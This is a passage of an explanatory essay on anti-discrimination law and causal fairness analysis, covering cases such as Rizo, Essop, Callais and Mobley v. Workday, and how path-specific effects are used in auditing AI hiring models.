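Aileen Rizo worked as a maths consultant for the Fresno County Office of Education. The county set starting pay by adding 5 percent to each new employee's previous salary and finding the matching step on its pay scale. In 2012 she learned that a male colleague doing the same work had started on a higher step. In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held that only job-related factors can excuse a pay gap between men and women doing the same work, and that previous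 pay isn't one, even in combination with others. An employer may consider experience and training directly, but previous pay can carry earlier employers' discrimination into the new salary. Under a 5 percent rule, an equally able man and woman who previously earned $55,000 and $50,000 would start $5,250 apart. Some judges agreed that Rizo should win but thought the majority went too far in ruling out previous pay altogether.

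Other appeals courts have read "factor other than sex" more literally. The Seventh Circuit held in 2005 that previous pay qualifies, and in 2023 the Second Circuit rejected the requirement that the factor be job-related. Under the Equal Pay Act, the pathway sex → previous pay → salary is therefore forbidden in San Francisco but permitted in Milwaukee, which is in the Seventh Circuit. A company that sells pay-setting software in both cities has to follow the stricter rule or build two versions.

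*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) concerned an employee fired at 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service that his pension required. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, though it breaks a separate pensions law. Older workers tend to have served longer, but a 35-year-old who joined at 25 could be about to qualify while a 62-year-old hired last year would be years away. The Court added that an employer would be discriminating by age if it used pension status as a stand-in for age, on the assumption that people close to a pension are old.

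A variable such as length of service can be a factor separate from age or a proxy for it, depending on why the employer uses it. A learned model has no motive to examine, but an inspector could vary age and length of service separately and see which one changes the score. An employer whose model ignores age might still face a disparate-impact claim, since the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the age discrimination statute in 2005. The employer can defend itself by showing that the model relies on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is a lighter burden than showing business necessity.

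### Justification in Britain and the European Union

The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. An employer may use a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage only if the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires the criterion to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". A European employer must prove that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim, whereas in the United States the claimant has to identify such a measure. The size of the disparity also matters more in Europe, because judges weigh the harm to the group against the employer's need.

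The choice of what an AI system should predict can require this kind of justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and bad public transport will make them late more often, so they will count as worse employees even if they do the job better. The company would have to show that punctuality matters enough to outweigh this disadvantage, and that it could not measure the quality of the work instead.

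A claimant does not have to explain how the disadvantage arises. The UK Home Office required staff to pass a test, the Core Skills Assessment, before certain promotions. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40 percent of the white rate, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37 percent of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody could explain either gap. The Court of Appeal thought the claimants had to explain why the test disadvantaged their group, but in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) the UK Supreme Court ruled that they did not. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. An employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing, for example, that the candidate failed because he did not prepare.

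In *Essop*, the causal path from ethnicity to the test score was unexplained, but the claimants could still require the Home Office to justify its test. Similarly, a claimant challenging an opaque hiring model could proceed before anyone knew which variables the model relied on.

A pathway rule is harder to apply to a factor that is itself defined using the protected attribute. In the 1980s, Eastleigh Borough Council let people of state pension age swim free. Peter James and his wife were both 61. The state pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75p. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination, because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. British law allows no general justification for direct sex discrimination, so the council's aim of helping people on low incomes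 was not a defence.

An engineer who held pension status fixed and changed only sex would have found no effect on price, because the council treated every pensioner alike. But the definition of pension status included sex, so at 61 a person's sex determined whether he or she had reached pension age. The mediator in the graph sex → pension status → price therefore only seems neutral, unlike length of service in *Hazen Paper*, which can differ between two people of the same age. Before treating a factor as a permitted mediator, an inspector has to check whether its definition already includes the attribute.

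### Race, party and electoral maps

In April 2026 the US Supreme Court considered a factor that closely tracks race but isn't defined by it. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids electoral practices that leave minority voters with less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. About a third of Louisiana's population is Black, but its 2022 map gave Black voters a majority in only one of six congressional districts. After a federal court found that this probably violated the Act, the state drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters challenged the new map. The Court held six to three in *Louisiana v. Callais* that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*).

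The Court also required future Section 2 plaintiffs to show circumstances that support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. They need an alternative map that meets all of the state's legitimate goals equally well, and those goals can include partisan advantage. In effect, the Court allowed race to affect district lines through party preference but not directly. A legislature that splits up a Black neighbourhood can answer that it was splitting up a Democratic one. Plaintiffs would then have to show that it treated Black Democrats worse than white Democrats, which is hard where there are few white Democratic areas to compare.

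Justice Kagan objects in her dissent that the new requirements exploit the close link between race and party and legislators' freedom to draw maps for partisan gain. She compares it to "shooting fish in a barrel". Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) adds that protecting incumbents also seems to count as a legitimate goal, so a state could refuse a new majority-Black district because it would unseat an incumbent. The criticism is a persuasive account of how a permitted pathway can defeat the rule it belongs to. A state does not have to show that it needs to favour a party, whereas Duke Power had to show that its jobs required a diploma.

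Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee responded to *Callais* by adopting new maps within weeks. On 2 June the Supreme Court let Alabama use a 2023 map that lacked a second majority-Black district, although a three-judge court had found both before and after *Callais* that the legislature meant to dilute Black votes. That court had considered the partisan explanation and rejected it.

### The Justice Department's June opinion

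A week later the Justice Department applied *Callais* to employment. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they expose employers to liability for unequal results alone and so pressure employers to make decisions by race. It argued that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

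Under the office's proposal, an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to prove that this practice, and no outside factor, caused the disparity, and would also have to identify an equally effective alternative. The claimant would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable. The office also rejected the guidelines' requirement for validation studies, which can involve up to 34 "essential" items of documentation. Under this approach, the hospital could probably defend its model by pointing to a plausible link between written answers and coding.

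The opinion lists high school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power for using such a requirement. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of hidden intent, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced new tests on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Court accepted that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent and still found a violation. Congress later added disparate impact to a statute that already banned intentional discrimination, which makes it hard to read the disparate impact provision as only a way of detecting intent.

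The constitutional concern is stronger. An employer that must watch its racial results has a reason to act on race, and in *Ricci* the Court expressly left open whether fear of a disparate-impact suit could ever justify doing so. The office treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet under the office's third limit, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. A developer therefore risks an intentional-discrimination claim for retraining the hospital's model to shrink the gap, or a disparate-impact claim for leaving it alone. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) warns employers about the same dilemma.

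The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and they can use statistics as evidence of intent. The office did not address age claims. State law still applies, and New York recently amended its human rights law to confirm that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its effects.

The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as the end of "the primary legal weapon" behind diversity quotas. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), economists and lawyers advised employers to keep checking their results. One of them, Stefanie Camfield, pointed out that disputes over current decisions will probably reach court after President Trump leaves office. Their advice seems sound for anyone who deploys a hiring model, because the opinion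 changes how the federal government enforces the law but gives employers little protection from private suits.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private suit over AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Workday's software screens applicants for many large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead.

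Workday had argued that Mobley could not identify a specific practice because its tools varied from one employer to another. Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening as the practice because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the tools shared a discriminatory component. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim and treated the AI recommendation system as a unified policy. For now, the plaintiffs do not have to identify which input or pathway in the software disadvantages them.

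On 22 June 2026 Lin let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim about proxies. The plaintiffs allege that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. The pathway would run from disability to medical leave, then to a gap in work history, and then to the score. The ruling was procedural (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Lin decided that the plaintiffs had permission to add the allegation, which is still unproved. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the screening from its headquarters there.

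Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and ignores protected traits. That statement would not settle a dispute over a gap in someone's work history, which might indicate out-of-date skills or past illness. In July the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

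The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests for this reason. Beeler ordered Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, but not its customers' applicant records. The plaintiffs have asked the customers for those records, and some have told them to ask Workday.

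## Drawing the rule as a causal graph

Anyone who checks a pathway rule has to draw the causal graph before running any test, and has to say which pathway causes the disadvantage. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* do not yet have to say which pathway in Workday's software disadvantages them.

### From a rule to a graph

Suppose a city uses an AI model to score applicants for building inspector jobs, and lets race affect the score only through qualifications the job requires. The city already removes names from the applications. An auditor could draw this rule in four steps.

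1. List the variables: race, age, an engineering degree, years of experience on building sites, and the score. The list should include things that matter even if the city has no data on them, such as relatives in the trade.
2. Place the arrows. Race may influence who gets a degree and who gets site work. A degree may also influence experience, because contractors like to hire graduates. Degree and experience both influence the score.
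3. Mark each mediator as permitted or forbidden.
4. Record who made each decision, with what authority and for what reason, so that a judge or a later auditor can challenge it.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an arrow means only that one variable may influence another, while a missing arrow means that it certainly does not. An auditor who omits the arrow from race to experience has assumed that contractors never turned Black applicants away, and every later calculation will depend on that assumption.

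The direct arrow from race to the score represents every route that nobody listed. If the auditor forgets to list site experience, its influence will look like a direct effect of race. A defendant therefore has a reason to list many mediators, and a claimant has a reason to list few.

Data alone may not show where the arrows go. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* with two imaginary worlds that produce identical tables. Each table lists a person's race as a number A, two measurements E and T, and how well the person does the job. In the first world, race influences E, E influences performance, and T is E minus A. In the second, race influences performance, performance influences T, and E is T plus A. The most accurate model gives each person a score equal to E in both worlds. If the rule permits E, the model complies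 in the first world, but in the second it is adding race to T.

Such an exact match would be a strange coincidence in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that designing a predictor can naturally produce one. The auditor has to get the arrows from other sources, such as interviews with contractors, employment records or experiments.

### The standard fairness model

Few organisations could draw every arrow with confidence. Plečko and Bareinboim's template, the standard fairness model, sorts variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. The attribute influences the mediators; it is correlated with the confounders but does not influence them. In the city's graph, degree and experience are mediators, and age is a confounder if Black applicants tend to be younger than white ones. The auditor must assume that no unlisted variable influences,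 say, both experience and the score, but does not need to know how the variables within a group affect one another.

Even this sorting can be disputed. Plečko and Bareinboim use zip code as an example of a confounder. But in many American cities, race has influenced where people could live, which would make zip code a mediator.

The business-necessity set contains the variables through which the protected attribute is allowed to affect the decision. The name comes from the legal defence, but an analyst chooses the variables, and a court might disagree with the choice. In the basic template, the analyst must put all the mediators in the set or leave them all out.

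Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate that the direct effect of sex was about $9,980 and the effect through the mediators (marital and family status, education, and information about the job) was about $5,126. Their hypothetical analyst leaves the mediators out of the business-necessity set, so the $5,126 counts as evidence of disparate impact, in a looser sense than a court would use. She would not have tested that amount if she had included them.

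Few laws would treat marriage and education alike, so most real rules need a finer division. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates AI résumé screeners, separates job-relevant qualifications from demographic proxies and notes that the interpretation depends on the legal and social context. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes a spectrum from permitting no pathways, which requires equal average predictions across groups, to permitting all of them, which requires a given prediction to mean the same thing for every group.

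The record should also state whether each permission covers only the model's prediction or also the effect of turning that prediction into a decision. Suppose a model gives members of one group a 51 percent chance of doing well and members of another a 49 percent chance, and the employer hires everyone above 50 percent. The employer then hires everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, although their predicted chances differ by only two percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Weak business necessity lets the attribute influence the prediction along a pathway but does not let the cut-off add to that influence. Strong business necessity allows both.

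### One degree, two verdicts

Suppose white applicants to the city score nine points higher on average than Black applicants, and each arrow adds a fixed number of points whatever the values of the other variables. The auditor finds no direct effect of race and no effect of age.

The building department wants the city to permit the degree, because inspectors check structural calculations and engineering courses teach them. The civil rights office wants the city to forbid it. Several of the best inspectors have no degree, and the schools that most local Black pupils attend do not teach the maths that engineering courses require. That argument resembles the one that defeated Duke Power. Both positions are defensible, and they lead to opposite verdicts on the same scores:

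| Pathway | Contribution to the gap | If the city permits the degree | If the city forbids the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| race → degree → score | 5 points | permitted | forbidden |
| race → degree → experience → score | 2 points | permitted | disputed |
| race → experience → score | 2 points | permitted | permitted |
| Total forbidden influence | | 0 points | 5 or 7 points |

The disputed pathway runs through one mediator that the city forbids and another that it permits. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints on such cases. Under the skeptic viewpoint, every pathway from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, one the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Experience is a resolving variable here, so the disputed pathway is acceptable and the forbidden total is 5. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every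 pathway is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If the city treats the degree as a proxy, the forbidden total is 7.

A skeptic forbids mediators that nobody has classified, while a benevolent auditor permits them. This difference matters a great deal for a model that reads free text, because the model may pick up thousands of features that no one listed. The essay exception in *SFFA* seems to fit the skeptic viewpoint, since it lets race count only through a quality that the applicant shows.

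A graph can also show when removing a proxy is not enough. Kilbertus and colleagues show that withholding a proxy from a model works if the proxy influences none of the remaining inputs. The city strips names from applications, but if contractors chose whom to hire partly by name, names have already affected applicants' experience, and the score will still reflect that effect.

### Why permitting one mediator can mean permitting another

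The civil rights office might suggest a compromise in which the city permits the path through experience but forbids the path through the degree. This is easy to calculate in the table, where every arrow adds a fixed number of points. It is much harder if the model gives extra points only to applicants who have both the experience and the degree.

A Black applicant without a degree might have earned one, and got more site work as a result, if he had been white. To let race act through experience alone, the auditor must give him the experience he would have had as a white graduate, then score him as someone without a degree. No real applicant has a degree when contractors hire him but lacks it when the model scores him, so the data contain no direct evidence of how such people would fare.

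Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, give a condition that avoids this problem. In their system, a pathway is permitted if it contains at least one member of the business-necessity set B. The effects along the permitted pathways are identified, meaning that an analyst can calculate them from the data under the assumptions in the graph, if B is "backward closed":

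for every variable V in B, pa(V) ∩ De(A) ⊆ B.

Here pa(V) is the set of variables with arrows into V, and De(A) is the set of variables that the attribute influences. In words, anyone who permits a mediator must also permit each of its direct causes that the attribute influences. The city could permit the degree alone or both the degree and experience, but not experience alone, because race influences the degree and the degree influences experience.

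Okanović and colleagues illustrate the condition with an analyst who asks a language model to write stories about job applicants. She permits sex to affect salary through education. This covers the pathways from education to salary, both direct and through employment, but not the pathway that reaches employment without passing through education. Her set is closed because none of the attributes the model generates influences education.

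The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, because stronger assumptions, such as that the effects along the arrows add up, can also make the effects calculable. It is also not a test of fairness. If the city permits the degree only to make the calculation easier, it has changed its rule to suit the method. It would do better to keep the rule and either state the extra assumptions or admit that it cannot measure compliance.

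### Ranks and ratings that already carry bias

Lawyers have argued for decades about how to classify mediators such as academic rank in pay cases. Suppose an expert's regression shows that women at a university earn $9,000 less than men with the same years of experience, but only $1,000 less than men who also hold the same rank. The university argues that it pays full professors more, and the women reply that it promoted them more slowly than men.

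If the employer discriminated in promotions, rank is a tainted variable, meaning that discrimination helped determine it. Including rank in the regression then hides most of the pay gap, because the employer's earlier discrimination is already reflected in rank. But if promotions were fair, leaving rank out treats an ordinary pay scale as discrimination. An expert who includes rank has in effect marked the pathway sex → rank → pay as permitted, perhaps without noticing.

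*Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) is the Supreme Court's main ruling on which factors such a regression must include. Until 1965 the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service kept Black employees in a separate branch and paid them less, and some of the pay gap remained after the branches merged. In the employees' regression, which controlled for education, length of service and job title, Black employees earned $331 less than comparable white employees in 1974. The appeals court rejected the regression because it omitted other influences on pay, such as raises that varied by county.

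The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote, in an opinion that every justice joined on this point, that omitting a variable will normally affect "the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility", so employees can win with a regression that leaves some factors out. He also criticised the employer for listing other possible factors without trying to show that they explained the gap.

*Bazemore* therefore helps claimants whose regression omits a variable, but it gives judges no test for when a variable is too tainted to include. The employees' own regression included job title. If discrimination had also kept Black employees in lower job titles, the $331 estimate understated the effect of discrimination on their pay. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), a federal appeals court accepted rank as a control because the women who sued had not shown that the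 university awarded it unfairly. Under that approach, the pathway through rank is permitted unless someone proves that promotions were biased.

The most direct way to resolve how to treat rank is to extend the graph backwards to include the promotion decision. Sex might influence rank through publications, which the university is allowed to reward, and through a biased promotions committee, which would be a forbidden pathway. The auditor would classify these pathways separately instead of giving rank a single label. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that judging every pathway is more complete, but call it "tedious in practice". It also requires records of publications and committee votes that an employer may not have kept.

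Supervisors' ratings raise the same problem, and a developer can make it worse by training a hiring model to predict them. The bias is then in what the model is trained to predict, so the auditor could approve every input and still miss it.

### Whether race can be a separate variable

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to treat race and education as separate things, as the graph has so far. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Discrimination experiments that change only an applicant's apparent race follow the same logic.

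Kohler-Hausmann objects that this makes sense only if race is skin colour or some other outward sign. Most academics and judges say they believe race is a social construct that slavery, segregation and immigration law created and gave meaning to. On that view, the schools, neighbourhoods and jobs that the graph treats as effects of race are part of what race is. Two applicants of different races with the same degree differ in more than race, because race affects what the degree means. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", which describes and evaluates an action at once, so no one can first detect it neutrally and then decide whether it is wrong.

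The philosopher Lily Hu applies a similar argument to path-specific fairness in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019). In her example, Jamal, who is Black, has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To test whether an employer treated him fairly, an analyst must describe the white applicant he would have been, whom Hu calls Greg. Greg might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if the analyst corrects for that school's grade gap between Black and white pupils, or a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby if the analyst uses the national gap. The gaps are all real, and the analyst cannot tell from causal facts which one is relevant. Hu concludes that people choose among causal graphs using moral judgements they have already made about the outcomes.

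Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the argument to studies that define the cause as a decision-maker's perception of race. They cite evidence that typically Black names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's wealth and criminal record. A researcher who holds those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect of perceiving race. That may be the right comparison, but it has to be justified by a view about which applicants deserve equal treatment. The problem of tainted variables therefore extends well beyond one university's promotions, since any mediator may carry some of the social meaning of race.

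They think that each test for discrimination, like each reading of *SFFA*, depends on a theory of race and equality, but they do not conclude that such tests are impossible. They seem right about this dependence, which defeats any claim that a graph can discover a neutral line between race and its mediators. The objection is weaker against a graph that records a line drawn by someone with legal authority. The three Gregs are still a problem for such a graph, because an auditor cannot tell from the label "education: permitted" which school or grade average to give Greg.

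### Changing the signals of race

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that experimenters need only change a signal of race, not race itself. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with typically Black or typically white names, and the résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. The names mattered only because employers took them as signs of race. The experimenters had surveyed people beforehand and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black but which respondents did not recognise as Black.

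The experimenter changes the signal S to the value it would have had if the category C were different, then looks at the outcome Y. Weinberger compares this to the art market. The value buyers place on authenticity is a social fact, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This would measure an effect of authenticity without implying that authenticity is just a label.

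The method works less well as the number of signals grows. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than they had liked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People read a smile differently in a man and a woman, so this result doesn't show that Clinton had not suffered from sexism. A fairer test might have changed the smiling as well, and then perhaps the voice and the jokes. Weinberger accepts that once the list of things to change has no clear end, asking how viewers would have treated a male Clinton is hardly different from asking how society treats male and female politicians.

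A model that screens short résumés is close to the 2004 experiment, while one that reads personal essays is closer to the debate, because almost any detail of an essay can signal race.

Weinberger's reply therefore shows that narrow tests can have a causal meaning, and it gives a good reason to want one. A law against racial discrimination has to distinguish rejecting someone because of race from rejecting someone out of personal dislike, which seems hard to do without considering what difference race made. The reply does not settle which signals to change, how to separate race from class, or which pathways count as discrimination. Weinberger (2024), in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, adds that race and qualifications may be separate enough in some settings for a model to treat them as independent, even if they never fully are. Anyone who uses that simplification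 must justify it for each system.

### Describing race at two levels

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to putting race and the things that make it up into the same graph. Its example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed graph of the bird's behaviour would include shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one would include only red and blue. A rule called an alignment links the two graphs by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

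A simple causal graph is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if making a change in the detailed graph and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change. Suppose a bird pecks at red objects but not blue ones, and the detailed graph records an object's shade while the simple graph records only its colour. Changing the object from crimson to cyan in the detailed graph stops the pecking, and so does changing it from red to blue in the simple one. If the bird pecked at crimson but not scarlet, the abstraction would fail because "red" would have no single effect. Engineers can use the same test to check whether a simple causal graph correctly summarises a neural network, with activations in place of shades.

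An object can't change from red to blue without changing its shade, so it makes no sense to draw an arrow between color and shade. Mossé and colleagues treat race similarly. They put race in a simple graph and names, appearance, ancestry and schooling in a detailed one. An alignment between the graphs states how these features combine to make up a person's race. Race can then be a cause even if Kohler-Hausmann is right that schooling is part of it. Mossé and colleagues argue that Weinberger cannot easily accept this, because if schooling and social position are only signals of race, very little is left for race itself to be.

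Their framework does not determine what belongs in the alignment or which comparison matters. Suppose an experimenter sends a man and a woman to job interviews, both wearing skirts. Clothing may be part of gender, but the experimenter can hold it fixed to compare men who break gender norms with women who follow them. The reason for making this comparison is a moral view about who deserves similar treatment.

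This helps to defend pathway rules. Even if a Black applicant's perseverance through racist abuse is part of what being Black has meant in his life, a court can require a university to compare him with a white applicant who persevered as much. Likewise, the city can accept that education partly constitutes race and still permit the pathway through the degree. It must then justify that choice with reasons about the job and fairness, because it can no longer say that the degree has nothing to do with race.

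Whether race has a consistent effect is partly an empirical question. Changing Greg to Jamal on a résumé and changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may both change the race a reader infers, but they could affect the decision by different amounts. If the amounts differ, an auditor who tests only names has not measured "the effect of race". Mossé and colleagues say it is an open question whether any plausible alignment would hold across many settings. For a single AI model, the auditor can make both changes and compare the scores, though the universities may also differ in ways the rule allows the model to consider.

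## Calculating how much influence runs along each pathway

A causal graph can show which pathways a rule forbids, but not how much influence runs along them. Suppose a university has an easy department and a hard one, and its applicants belong to group 0 or group 1. The rule lets group affect admission through an applicant's choice of department, but not directly. The figures in this example are invented, and we assume that nothing outside the graph influences more than one of its variables, so there is no confounding.

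| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to the hard department | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Admission rate, easy department | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Admission rate, hard department | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Admission rate overall | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Changing group from 0 to 1 lowers the overall rate by 0.19. This total effect combines influence along both pathways. An auditor needs to know how much of it runs along the forbidden direct arrow.

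### Direct and indirect effects

One way to isolate the direct arrow is to send every applicant to the same department and change only their group. The resulting controlled direct effect is −0.10 at the easy department and zero at the hard one. Neither number describes the whole university, because applicants do not all go to one department.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proposed leaving each person's mediator at the value it would naturally have had. Let Y(a, M(b)) stand for the admission of someone whom the departments treat as a member of group a, but who chooses a department as a member of group b. For a change from group 0 to group 1, with E meaning the average over the population, the definitions are:

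- total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

If there is no confounding, the auditor can calculate the mixed cases by combining one group's admission rates with the other group's department choices. If people applied like group 0 but departments treated them like group 1, their admission rate would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. For the opposite mixture, it would be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

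| | Apply like group 0 | Apply like group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments treat them like group 0 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Departments treat them like group 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The natural direct effect is the step down the left-hand column, from 0.48 to 0.41, or −0.07. The natural indirect effect is the step along the top row, from 0.48 to 0.32, or −0.16. In general, where m runs over the values of the mediator:

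direct = Σ [E(Y | 1, m) − E(Y | 0, m)] × P(m | 0)

indirect = Σ E(Y | 0, m) × [P(m | 1) − P(m | 0)]

The direct effect is therefore an average of the controlled effects, weighted by where group 0 applies.

Pearl explains both effects with a hiring example. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change if men instead had the same spread of qualifications as women. Pearl presents the direct effect as a literal translation of a 1996 ruling in which an appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same".

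The indirect effect also predicts the gap that would remain if employers could no longer tell which applicants were women. Likewise, if the university hid applicants' group from both departments and they admitted everyone at group 0's rates, the gap between the groups would fall only from 19 percentage points to 16.

### Why a pathway has no single contribution

The direct effect of −0.07 and the indirect effect of −0.16 add up to −0.23, but the total effect is −0.19. The extra 0.04 comes from counting some of the harm twice. Only the easy department penalizes group 1, by 10 points. When people apply like group 1 instead of group 0, 40 percent of them move from the easy department to the hard one, which has no penalty. The direct effect still counts the penalty for these people (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04), and the indirect effect also counts the harm from their move.

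Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes the extreme case, in which either pathway alone would produce the outcome, so adding the two effects counts it twice. The effects do sum to the total if the equations are linear and the variables do not interact. If the attribute adds c points directly to the outcome and a points to a mediator, and each point of the mediator adds b to the outcome, the direct effect is c, the indirect effect is ab and the total is c + ab.

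Reversing the change gives different numbers. If the departments treated group 1 like group 0, but group 1's members still applied where they do now, their admission rate would rise from 0.29 to 0.32. This direct effect is only +0.03 because 30 percent of group 1 apply to the department with the penalty, compared with 70 percent of group 0. The reverse indirect effect is +0.12.

Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, concludes that a pathway's "contribution" is ambiguous. A path-specific effect describes what happens when a particular change travels along some pathways and not others, so the effect of changing an applicant's race from Black to white may differ in size from the effect of changing it from white to Black.

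The total still divides into parts that add up if the second step starts where the first one ended. Going down the table from 0.48 to 0.41 and then across to 0.29 gives −0.07 − 0.12 = −0.19, where the −0.12 is the reverse indirect effect with its sign flipped. Going across first and then down gives −0.16 − 0.03 = −0.19. Pearl proved that both sums work in general. But the direct arrow accounts for 7 of the 19 points in the first sum and 3 in the second, and the admissions data give no reason to prefer either.

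Chiappa and Gillam define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which gives −0.12 in this example, while Pearl's definition gives −0.16. An auditor who reports "the indirect effect" should therefore include the formula.

The choice of direction matters in a legal dispute. Pearl's version of the court's question starts with men and has employers treat them as women. Weinberger starts with a Black applicant and asks whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had not been Black but had the same qualifications. For the two departments, Pearl's version gives a direct effect of 7 points and Weinberger's gives 3. If the auditor tolerated a direct effect of up to 5 points, the university would fail Pearl's test and pass Weinberger's.

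Weinberger's direction seems the better measure of harm to group 1. Of every 1,000 applicants from that group, 30 more would have got in if the departments had treated them like group 0. The 7 points measure the harm group 0 avoids by not being treated like group 1. An auditor should choose the direction before seeing the results, and then publish both figures.

Weinberger also asks whether discrimination belongs to a pathway or to a path-specific effect. Suppose the easy department's reputation becomes so bad that nobody in group 1 applies there. The reverse direct effect falls to zero, although the department would still mark down anyone from group 1 who did apply. Pearl gives a medical example with the same structure, in which a drug works only with aspirin and the patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. If aspirin is held at zero, its level without the drug, the drug appears to have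 no direct effect. If a rule governs how a decision-maker treats people, the department's penalty violates it even if the penalty currently affects nobody, so an auditor should report the controlled effect at each department as well as the averages.

### Effects along chosen pathways

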